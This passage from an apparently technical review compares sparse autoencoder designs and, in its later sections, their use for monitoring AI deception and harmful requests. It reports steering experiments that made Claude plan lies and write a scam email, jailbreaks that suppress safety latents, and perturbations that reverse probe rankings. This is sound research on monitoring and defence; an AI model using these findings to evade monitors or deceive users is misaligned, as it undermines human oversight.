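Nesting had the largest effect. Like BatchTopK, the Matryoshka SAE selects its latents with a shared threshold, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the nested loss. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption was about a third of BatchTopK's at k = 20, a fifth at k = 40 and an eighth at k = 80. At k = 20 and k = 40, nesting reduced absorption roughly as much as quadrupling the budget did. The Matryoshka SAE had 0.105 at k = 20 and 0.056 at k = 40, while BatchTopK had 0.116 at k = 80 and 0.064 at k = 160. The Matryoshka SAE explained 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points less of the variance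 than BatchTopK at each budget.

At k = 320 the order reverses, and the Matryoshka SAE has the most absorption of the four. It isn't clear why. A budget that is too large leaves the dictionary underdetermined, which may affect the small inner dictionaries first. It could also be an unlucky training run, which can't be ruled out because Stępień and colleagues give no error bars. The SAE's score for removing biased concepts was 0.210 at both k = 160 and k = 320, so it did not get worse in general.

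Splitting shows a similar pattern at small budgets. At k = 20, TopK used an average of 3.0 latents per first letter, BatchTopK 2.9, SoftSAE 2.4 and Matryoshka 1.1. From k = 80 upwards, all four averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Across 26 letters, a difference of 0.1 is about three latents, so the small differences at these larger budgets mean very little.

All these numbers come from one layer of one model and a test that covers only first letters. The size of the effect varies between studies. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption of 0.49 for BatchTopK at k = 40, almost twice the 0.267 in the table, while their figure for the Matryoshka SAE, 0.05, was close to the table's. Their dictionary was four times as wide, which probably explains much of the difference, although they also trained on different text.

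The table leaves out JumpReLU, one of the six baselines in Bussmann and colleagues' tests, because they show its results only in graphs. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than the alternatives in those tests. The earlier experiments on Gemma Scope found absorption in every JumpReLU SAE, so separate thresholds don't prevent it. To tell whether they reduce it compared with BatchTopK's shared threshold, we would need a table with results for both rules at the same L0.

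### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The first 2,048 latents of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs are especially prone to hedging.

An inner dictionary with a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short" can mix the two concepts in that latent, for the same reason that Chanin and colleagues' single-latent SAEs mixed concepts. In those SAEs, when a specific concept accompanied a general one 20% of the time and never occurred without it, the latent's component along the specific concept was about a quarter the size of its component along the general one.

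They also found an example in a real model. After training an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B, they added one more latent and continued training. The new latent activated on code that loads stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. The "rel" latent had apparently contained part of the stylesheet concept before the new latent was added.

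Hedging would also explain the negative components that Costa and colleagues saw between siblings. Suppose a parent latent contains 0.1 of each of its three children's directions. When the first child is present, the parent supplies 0.1 of all three directions, so the first child's latent has to add 0.9 of its own direction and subtract 0.1 of each of the others. If every child's latent does the same, any two of them have a cosine of about −0.2.

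The absorption score doesn't detect hedging. A hedged "starts with S" latent can be active on every word that starts with S, and so get a perfect score, even if its direction contains a little of "short" and many other words. The low absorption scores of Matryoshka SAEs are therefore good evidence that their general latents have fewer gaps, but not that those latents are free of other features.

Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two problems push the general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption adds a negative component of the specific concept, and hedging adds a positive one. They therefore gave the error at each level its own weight β:

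loss = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + βₙ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

One experiment used a toy dataset with one general and three specific concepts, and an SAE with a single inner level containing one latent. With a weight of 0 on the inner level's error, which gives an ordinary SAE, the general latent showed absorption. When only the inner level's error determined that latent, it showed hedging. With a weight of 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE learned almost perfect latents.

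Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE and 0 gives plain BatchTopK. They trained ten SAEs at each setting, which makes these results more reliable than most in this area. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, did better than either extreme on sparse probing, splitting and one test of concept removal, and absorption remained low. Higher multiples did better on a second test of concept removal, which should measure much the same thing, and they say they don't fully understand why the results differ.

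Bussmann and colleagues had also tried smaller weights for the inner levels, which improved the model's predictions but increased absorption, and decided against them. The two results are compatible if a slight reduction removes some hedging and a larger one brings absorption back. No single set of weights can be right for every pair of concepts, because the amount of hedging depends on how often the specific concept accompanies the general one. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

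### Cost and consistency

In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, a Matryoshka SAE with five nested reconstructions took about 50% longer to train than an ordinary SAE, a modest slowdown compared with SoftSAE's on Gemma. The two-level design needs even less compute, because only the small SAEs of active general latents have to run. Muchane and colleagues found that it trained slightly faster than TopK with an auxiliary loss.

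A more serious concern is that another training run may not produce the same general latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that nesting encourages early latents to be general but doesn't guarantee the same ones in every run or at every budget. They trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in seven cycles. After each cycle, they ranked the latents in the smallest reconstruction by their estimated effect on the model's next-token predictions and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They copied these latents' encoder directions into the next SAE, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two cycles.

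This is indirect evidence of inconsistency. A latent could drop out because a new one ranked higher, even if the dictionary still contained the old latent's concept, and freezing the selected directions makes the runs dependent on one another. The 197 latents seem to be useful. When Martin-Linares and Ling replaced them with random directions, the new SAE almost stopped using the random directions during training, whereas it kept using the selected ones. An SAE built around the selected latents also had less absorption than the standard Matryoshka SAE.

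The budget also affected consistency. In shorter runs of four cycles, few latents carried over from one cycle to the next at k = 20 to 80, while many did at 160 and 320. Some of the budgets at which nesting most clearly reduces absorption in Stępień and colleagues' table are therefore among those at which the selected latents changed most between cycles. Training several independent Matryoshka SAEs at each budget and matching their latents would test consistency more directly.

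## Do rare features keep firing when the wording changes?

A latent may stay inactive on a text it should cover because of absorption or because the wording has changed. A latent that fires on "the patient stopped breathing" might not fire on "respiration ceased", and someone who has looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly wouldn't know. Researchers disagree about whether a larger sparsity budget makes this problem better or worse.

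### Measuring sensitivity

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define feature sensitivity as the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating snippets, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties, and counted how often the latent fired on them.

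In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, most of the latents tested fired reliably on new texts similar to their activating examples. But of 1,347 that looked clearly interpretable, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they fired on at most half of the new texts. Badly matched texts don't seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating examples.

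Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, use a narrower version of the measure. They take texts on which a latent is active, have GPT-4o paraphrase them, and check whether the latent stays active:

sensitivity = (paraphrases on which the latent is active) / (paraphrases of texts on which it was active)

### Three widths and three budgets

Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents and k = 32, 64 or 128. They trained three SAEs for each of the nine combinations. They call a latent rare if it is active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. Averaged over the three widths, the results for rare latents were:

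| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Average sensitivity varied little with width, at 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from narrowest to widest. Reconstruction improved as sensitivity fell. At the largest width, the squared error dropped from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction would pick the least stable latents.

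Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to competition at the cutoff. A latent's margin is the difference between its score and the highest score that TopK rejects. Token B from the earlier example has scores of 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, so with k = 2 the second latent has a margin of 0.3. If a paraphrase raises the third latent's score to 2.9, the second latent drops out even though its own score hasn't changed. The table counts a cutoff as crowded when the lowest score kept and the highest score rejected differ by less than 0.01.

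### Outranked or too weak?

In one of their examples, GPT-4o rewrote "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". A rare latent ranked 128th on the original, the last place that k = 128 allows, with a margin of 0.022. On the paraphrase, it fell to 155th.

But this latent may never have been active. The SAE sets negative scores to zero after selecting the top k, and at k = 128 the last scores selected are often negative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that many latents in such examples had no positive score on the original text. A latent can therefore become inactive either because other latents displace it from the top k or because its score falls to zero or below while it is still in the top k.

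Their strongest-looking evidence for displacement doesn't distinguish between the two. They sorted latents into eight groups by margin and found that a paraphrase eliminated 94% of those nearest the cutoff, compared with 0.6% of those farthest away. But the groups contain 37,756 cases, almost 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every latent in the top 128, active or not. Latents in the third group had an average rank of about 120 after paraphrasing, which is still inside the top 128, yet 83% of them counted as lost. Many of them probably had scores of zero or below.

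A second test gives a weaker result. When one latent dropped out after a paraphrase and another stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At six other layers, the figure was between 75% and 85%. So the margin helps predict which latents will be lost. But all the active latents on a text have the same cutoff, so ranking them by margin is the same as ranking them by score. The test therefore can't show whether latents drop out because other latents had similar scores or because they were only weakly active themselves.

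With fixed scores, raising k increases the margin of every latent that was already active. On token B, raising k from 2 to 3 increases the second latent's margin from 0.3 to 0.6, but it also admits the third latent with a margin of 0.3. Average sensitivity can therefore fall because a larger k adds weak activations, even if the stronger ones become more stable.

Suppose a latent is active on 10 texts at k = 32 and stays active on 8 of their paraphrases. At k = 128, it is active on 30 texts and stays active on 18 of their paraphrases. Its sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although it now fires on more than twice as many paraphrases. The SAEs in the experiment were trained separately, so their dictionaries also differed, and the larger number of active texts may explain only part of the decline.

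Which latents count as rare also depends on k. With 12,288 latents, the average latent can be active on at most 0.26% of activation vectors at k = 32 and 1.04% at k = 128. The first figure is too low to count as rare, so many latents that count as rare at k = 128 would presumably have been excluded at k = 32.

### Which latents did the test cover?

Huang and colleagues left out latents active on less than 0.5% of activation vectors because those latents had too few examples, so the "rare" latents they tested were not very rare. In the SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128, this excluded about 74% of the latents that ever fired, probably including most latents for specific dangers. Tian and colleagues required only 15 activations in 2 million tokens, a minimum frequency several hundred times lower. In their million-latent SAE, frequency and sensitivity were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

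Huang and colleagues' own results also give only weak evidence that rarity causes the decline. When they raised width and k together, from 3,072 latents and k = 32 to 12,288 latents and k = 128, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of latents active on 5% to 50% of vectors fell by almost the same amount, from 0.683 to 0.617. Only the most common latents, those active on at least half of all vectors, were clearly more stable, falling from 0.998 to 0.956.

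A more serious limitation is that they gave the SAE only the average of the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text. An encoder computes each score as a weighted sum plus an offset, so a latent's score on the average vector is the average of its scores on the tokens. If a latent scores 5 on one token and −0.5 on 19 others, its average is about −0.2 and it counts as inactive. The test therefore misses many latents that respond strongly to a single token, and favours those with slightly positive scores throughout a text.

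One control experiment suggests that averaging distorts the results. Rare latents that were active on a text were also active on 45% of paraphrases of *unrelated* texts, far more than expected for latents that fire on at most 5% of ordinary activation vectors. Averaged vectors may well resemble one another more than individual token vectors do, in which case the measured sensitivity partly reflects what all averages have in common.

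Some latents should change their activation when the wording changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied a medical model that sometimes changed its answer about an X-ray when they rephrased the question. In a JumpReLU SAE for this model, they found a latent that tracked how the question was framed. Removing its contribution fully reversed 15% of 158 changed answers. A low sensitivity score for such a latent would mean that it was correctly tracking the framing.

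Paraphrasing is also only one way to change a text without changing the request. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) compared small edits to words and punctuation with larger changes, such as adding irrelevant context or wrapping the request in a different format. The larger changes shifted latent scores more in all 27 public SAEs they tested, across eight language models. They also selected latents that shifted consistently, and on new variants these moved in the same direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents. So the shifts are partly systematic, and random noise near a cutoff isn't the only reason a latent can drop out.

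### Rank stabilisation

Huang and colleagues propose a training method, pairwise rank stabilisation, that tries to keep latents active across paraphrases. For each pair of texts, it takes the R latents ranked just below the cutoff on the paraphrase and combines their scores into one reference value:

B = ln(average of eˢ over these R latents)

This is a kind of average that leans towards the higher scores. Each latent that was active on the original text then adds a penalty if its score s on the paraphrase isn't at least 0.01 above B:

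penalty = max(0, 0.01 − (s − B))

Suppose the scores on the paraphrase are 3.0, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2, with k = 2 and R = 2. Then B is about 2.36. If the fourth latent was active on the original, it adds a penalty of about 0.17, so training pushes its score up. The third latent also missed the cutoff, but it adds no penalty because its score is above B. The method therefore acts mainly on latents that have fallen well below the cutoff. In the main experiments, R was 8, and training added the average penalty, weighted by 0.004, to the reconstruction error.

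On 1,712 text pairs not used to choose these settings, the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 rose by 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555. Squared error rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.888. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already high, it rose by only 1.7 points, to 0.946. On Gemma 2 9B it fell by 0.8 points, to 0.639. Huang and colleagues suggest that Gemma had less room for improvement because its cutoff was less crowded, with 18% to 19% of texts below the 0.01 gap.

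But other results suggest that crowding isn't the main problem. Another training method, which directly widened the gap at the cutoff, cut the share of crowded texts in GPT-2 from 54% to 27%, but the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.585 to 0.428 on the smaller set of texts used for comparing methods, and the squared error quadrupled. Rank stabilisation raised their sensitivity to 0.707 on the same texts while leaving the share of crowded texts at 54%.

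It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from tracking meaning better. In the control experiment with unrelated texts, rank stabilisation raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the share active on an unrelated paraphrase from 0.452 to 0.507. The difference between the two therefore grew by only about one percentage point. Huang and colleagues also mention an audit in which false activations on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They leave open whether the method makes SAEs more useful for interpretation.

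### Would a threshold be more stable?

JumpReLU, and BatchTopK after training, compare each latent's score with a fixed threshold, so other latents on the same token can't displace it. When the paraphrase raised the third score on token B to 2.9, TopK with k = 2 dropped the latent with a score of 2.8, but a threshold of 2.6 would keep it.

If the paraphrase instead lowers every score on token B by 10%, TopK keeps the same two latents, while a threshold of 2.6 drops the second, whose score is now 2.52. Which rule is more stable therefore depends on whether rewording mostly changes the order of the scores or their overall size.

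Competition between latents can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that when other latents keep one inactive, they may prevent false detections of its concept as well as correct ones. This comparison assumes identical scores, so it doesn't show which rule works better after training, when the encoders differ.

Huang and colleagues tested JumpReLU on only one SAE, a public Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and did not test BatchTopK. After a paraphrase, 62% of the active latents closest to their thresholds stopped firing, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above. Across all 9,174 cases, the figure was about 24%. A threshold doesn't prevent instability, but these figures cover all active latents, not just rare ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the TopK results. The experiment also didn't vary the budget.

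Tian and colleagues did vary L0, and found the opposite trend. In 29 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity rose slightly with L0 when width stayed the same. The trend was similar across seven kinds of SAE, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, but the results were too noisy to rank the methods reliably. Width had a larger effect than Huang and colleagues found. In the JumpReLU SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and Matryoshka SAEs also became less sensitive as they got wider.

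The two trends are probably compatible because the studies started from different activations. Tian and colleagues tested each latent on its ten strongest snippets and five others chosen with a preference for strong activations. A larger budget makes it easier for a similar text to activate the latent, but adds few weak examples to their test. Huang and colleagues counted any activation on the original text, however weak, so a larger budget also changed which activations they tested.

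### Is the usual budget too large or too small?

Huang and colleagues' results seem to favour small budgets, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most public SAEs have too low an L0 and that about 200 works best for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Differences between the models could explain part of the conflict. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 entries, a third as many as Gemma 2 2B's. If the best L0 were proportional to this number, it would be about 67 for GPT-2 Small, and k = 128 would be too large. But sensitivity already fell between k = 32 and k = 64, so model size probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

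The selection rule probably explains little, since Tian and colleagues saw sensitivity rise with L0 across several rules, including TopK. Huang and colleagues trained on 10 million tokens, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on at least 500 million. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the drop in sensitivity from the smaller to the larger of their two main SAE settings grew with more training, from 0.9 percentage points after 200,000 tokens to 3.1 after a million and 6.5 after 10 million.

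The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged SAEs by their latents' directions and by how well a probe could use their scores, while Huang and colleagues counted whether latents were on or off. These measures can diverge, as in *SynthSAEBench*, where a higher L0 raised recall (the share of true cases caught) but lowered precision (the share of activations that are correct). When a latent fires falsely, no underlying concept keeps it active if the wording changes, so lower precision could reduce sensitivity even while the dictionary improves.

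If this is right, a researcher could train an SAE with a fairly high L0 and ignore weak activations when interpreting individual latents. To test this, one could train two SAEs on the same model, with L0s of 50 and 200, choose a cutoff for each latent that gives the same rate of false activations, and compare how many paraphrases of known examples each SAE detects.

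## Which assumption best serves the detection of safety-relevant concepts?

A safety researcher might want to use an SAE to detect when a model deceives its user or helps someone do harm. No selection rule is clearly best for this. When researchers have had labelled examples of what they wanted to detect, a linear probe has usually detected it better than an SAE. The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't yet know what to look for. A hierarchical dictionary with a separate threshold for each latent is probably the best choice in that situation, though the evidence for it is indirect.

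### What a detector needs

A detector for deception has to catch most cases, including kinds that rarely appear in training text. It must raise very few false alarms, because nearly all the text it processes will be harmless. Its result shouldn't depend on wording. It also shouldn't have gaps, such as a "deception" latent that stays inactive on scam emails because a "scam email" latent has absorbed the deception feature.

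False alarms are a bigger problem when the behavior being detected is rare. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company monitors a million conversations and the model deceives its user in 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest gives 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%, there are about 100 false alarms, and 47% of all alarms are correct. At that lower rate, catching 80% of the deceptive conversations instead of 90% would reduce the share of correct alarms only to 44%.

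A single latent has trouble meeting this standard because it can fire on any token. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about one token in 1,300. If its activations were independent across tokens, it would fire at least once in just over half of 1,000-token conversations. A latent for a rare concept should fire much less often, but a useful detector will probably still need a higher threshold than the SAE's own.

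Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. At an AUROC of 0.999, an average of 0.1% of honest conversations score higher than a deceptive one, which is about 1,000 honest conversations in the invented example.

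### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known safety-relevant latents come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an L1 penalty that left fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. They found latents for security flaws in code, sycophantic praise, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and "biding time" while hiding one's strength.

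Templeton and colleagues tested whether these latents affect behaviour by fixing a latent's score at a multiple of its highest observed value. With the "scam email" latent at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. With the "secrecy" latent at five times its maximum, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

They caution that a model can know about lies without lying, and that a model trained on many stories of betrayal should be expected to represent betrayal. They also say they have not shown that any of these latents are useful for safety in practice.

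Their examples support this caution. One of the texts that most strongly activated the "treacherous turns" latent was a complaint about companies that bring in adverts once they dominate a market. An alarm based on this latent would presumably go off in many harmless conversations about business or fiction. Templeton and colleagues didn't measure how often this would happen or how many real deceptions the alarm would catch.

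"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured how many concepts its dictionary was missing. Claude could name every London borough, but a search of the largest SAE found latents for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept had about an even chance when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. For the largest SAE, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this estimate, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion latents that fire.

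For rare safety-relevant concepts, then, the width of the dictionary and the text used to train it may matter more than the selection rule. The training text for these SAEs contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so examples of Claude deceiving a user were probably even rarer than stories about deception. However, Templeton and colleagues note that several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City.

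### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a realistic safety task, detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. They collected harmful and harmless requests and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. Jailbreaks are texts meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a harmful sentence. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

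The researchers expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can use any pattern in the activation vector, including accidental differences between the training sets, but a detector limited to a few meaningful latents might have to rely on the real concept.

The result was the opposite. A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't separate even the training examples well. A probe using about 20 latents separated them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

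Part of the problem was information the SAE had discarded. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these figures are differences in AUROC, the second drop would raise the number of honest conversations that outrank an average deceptive one in the invented example from at most 1,000 to nearly 50,000.

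Smith and colleagues offer several other explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, so even a perfect SAE might need many latents for it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. Accidental patterns may also have their own latents, in which case using fewer latents wouldn't favour the real concept. A commenter on their post suggested that the SAE may have found the model's own version of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the one in the datasets. Such a latent would do worse on this test but might be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

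This experiment seems to have used only JumpReLU SAEs, so it can't show whether another rule would have done better. Smith and colleagues became less optimistic about SAEs in general and moved most of their work to other topics. They also point to work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

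Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so their results depend less on how well any one task suits SAEs. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average scores differed most between the yes and no texts, and trained a probe on those latents.

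They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard kinds of probe would improve performance. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

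They also tried harder conditions in which SAEs might do better, reducing the training data to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of them. The lowest share of positives tested was 5%, which is 500 times the share in the invented example, so the results don't show how either kind of probe would cope with very rare events.

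On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, ordinary probes also generally did better. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Not all latents fail this way, since Templeton and colleagues had found many that respond to the same concept in several languages. But testing a latent only in English wouldn't show whether it works in other languages.

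Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They gave the probe each latent's highest score across the text instead of its score on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But when they also let the ordinary probe learn which tokens to read, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

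SAEs were more helpful for finding mistakes in the data. One latent that seemed to separate human writing from AI writing fired mainly on punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Smith and colleagues noticed from a question-mark latent that only their harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences before training, which probably helped the linear probes as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found that researchers could spot the same problems by looking at the texts that most activated ordinary probes.

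### Harmful requests and unsafe responses

Even a perfect detector of harmful requests may be the wrong one to use, because a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it, which is what its developers want. In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model declined. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave a high score of 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe responses correctly gave a low score of 0.069.

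A linear probe, trained on the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, predicted responses before the model had written anything. Other language models provided its labels by judging the eventual responses. On unseen requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. With only harmful requests, the AUROC for Llama was still 0.973, so the probe wasn't just detecting whether a request was harmful.

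Li and colleagues also show that a probe can easily look better than it is. In one test, probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by about 0.40 in AUROC. The same probes beat the best language-model judge by only 0.018 at detecting harmful requests and trailed it by 0.010 at predicting unsafe responses. In a test where the model took on different personas, the length of Llama's response alone gave an AUROC of 0.995.

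The probes were also fragile. Small, deliberate changes to the activations reversed the probes' ranking of examples in all ten configurations that Li and colleagues tested this way. Making such changes directly requires access to the model's internals, so this doesn't show that an ordinary user could cause the same reversal.

These results concern supervised probes, but the distinction matters at least as much for SAEs. A "harm" latent may respond to a request, a refusal, a news report or the model's own plan. Its name usually comes from texts the model did not write, so the name gives little information about which of these the latent would detect in a conversation.

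### Steering against jailbreaks

SAEs have done better at preventing unsafe responses than at detecting harmful requests. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to choose a correction that makes a model less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

The method compares the latent scores on a harmful request alone with the scores on the same words inside a jailbreak. It keeps the latents that shift consistently across many pairs and, when the model is in use, moves those latents back by their average shift. Standard steering instead computes the average shift of the whole activation vector. In the table, safety runs from 0 to 100. Neither method was allowed to lower any of three measures of the model's usefulness by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

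| Model | SAE rule | No defence | Standard steering | SAE steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BatchTopK | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

SAE steering had its largest advantage with BatchTopK and TopK, but the models also differed, so we can't rank the rules from this result. Assogba and colleagues tested the effect of the budget more directly with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0 values. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error was consistently related to the balance between safety and usefulness. They suspect the balance depends on whether the dictionary happens to contain useful directions for this task.

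Effective steering usually required tens to hundreds of latents, many hard to interpret. In Llama, descriptions of the 25 highest-ranked latents included musicians, drinks and Java code. All 25 activated more weakly in the jailbreaks, and 19 never fired. If attacks often work by suppressing latents, a detector that relies on a particular latent firing could miss the requests it is meant to catch.

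The final correction doesn't need an SAE. Once the researcher has fixed the latents and the size of their shifts, the correction just adds one constant vector to the model's activations. This suggests using an SAE to help find a useful direction and a simpler tool to apply it.

### How the selection rules compare

To compare selection rules on detection, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight kinds of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, including the original ReLU design, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better with plenty of balanced data, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. Their probes combined 16 latents, which can compensate for what any one of them misses, so the choice of rule may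 matter more when relying on a single latent.

For individual needs, the evidence comes mostly from tests that didn't involve safety:

| Need | Rule with the most support | What researchers measured | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few misses on rare concepts | TopK | Recovery of known concepts in artificial data | Whether this holds in language models |
| Few false alarms | JumpReLU | Better probing than BatchTopK at high L0 | False-alarm rates at realistic base rates |
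| Stability across wording | None | Conflicting effects of L0 on sensitivity | Which rule is most stable |
| No gaps in general concepts | Matryoshka | Less absorption of first letters | Whether "deception" behaves like a first letter |

TopK has the weakest case for detecting rare concepts. Nearly all the concepts it recovered in the artificial data were common. Because it allows only a fixed number of active latents per token, it could also miss a faint sign of deception on a token that involves many other concepts.

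JumpReLU's separate thresholds should help avoid false alarms, but the training process sets them without taking into account that missing a case of deception is worse than missing a comma.

Matryoshka SAEs have the clearest measured advantage, which is low absorption at most budgets. Deception is probably prone to absorption because it includes many specific kinds, such as scams, flattery and hidden motives, each of which could have its own latent. The drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is hedging, which could cause false alarms if, for example, a general "deception" latent also contains part of the "email" feature.

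A monitor can avoid part of this choice by skipping the selection rule and comparing a latent's raw score with a cutoff chosen for the alarm. Suppose a "deception" latent scores 2.5 on a token, but TopK sets it to zero because other latents score higher. A monitor that uses raw scores with a cutoff of 2 would still flag the token. The selection rule would then affect the monitor only through the directions the SAE learned in training. This follows from how the encoders work, but none of the studies above tested it for monitoring.

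Seen this way, a latent is a linear probe learned without labels. A supervised probe has the same form, but its weights are learned from labeled examples of the concept. As one would expect, supervised probes usually detect the concept better when good labels exist.

### What developers release

Public SAEs use different activation functions. Assogba and colleagues took their SAEs from public collections, with JumpReLU for Gemma, TopK for Llama and BatchTopK for Qwen.

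*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive recent collection of SAEs, covering every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs combine JumpReLU activations with a version of the Matryoshka training loss, which Google DeepMind (2025) credits with helping them detect more useful concepts.

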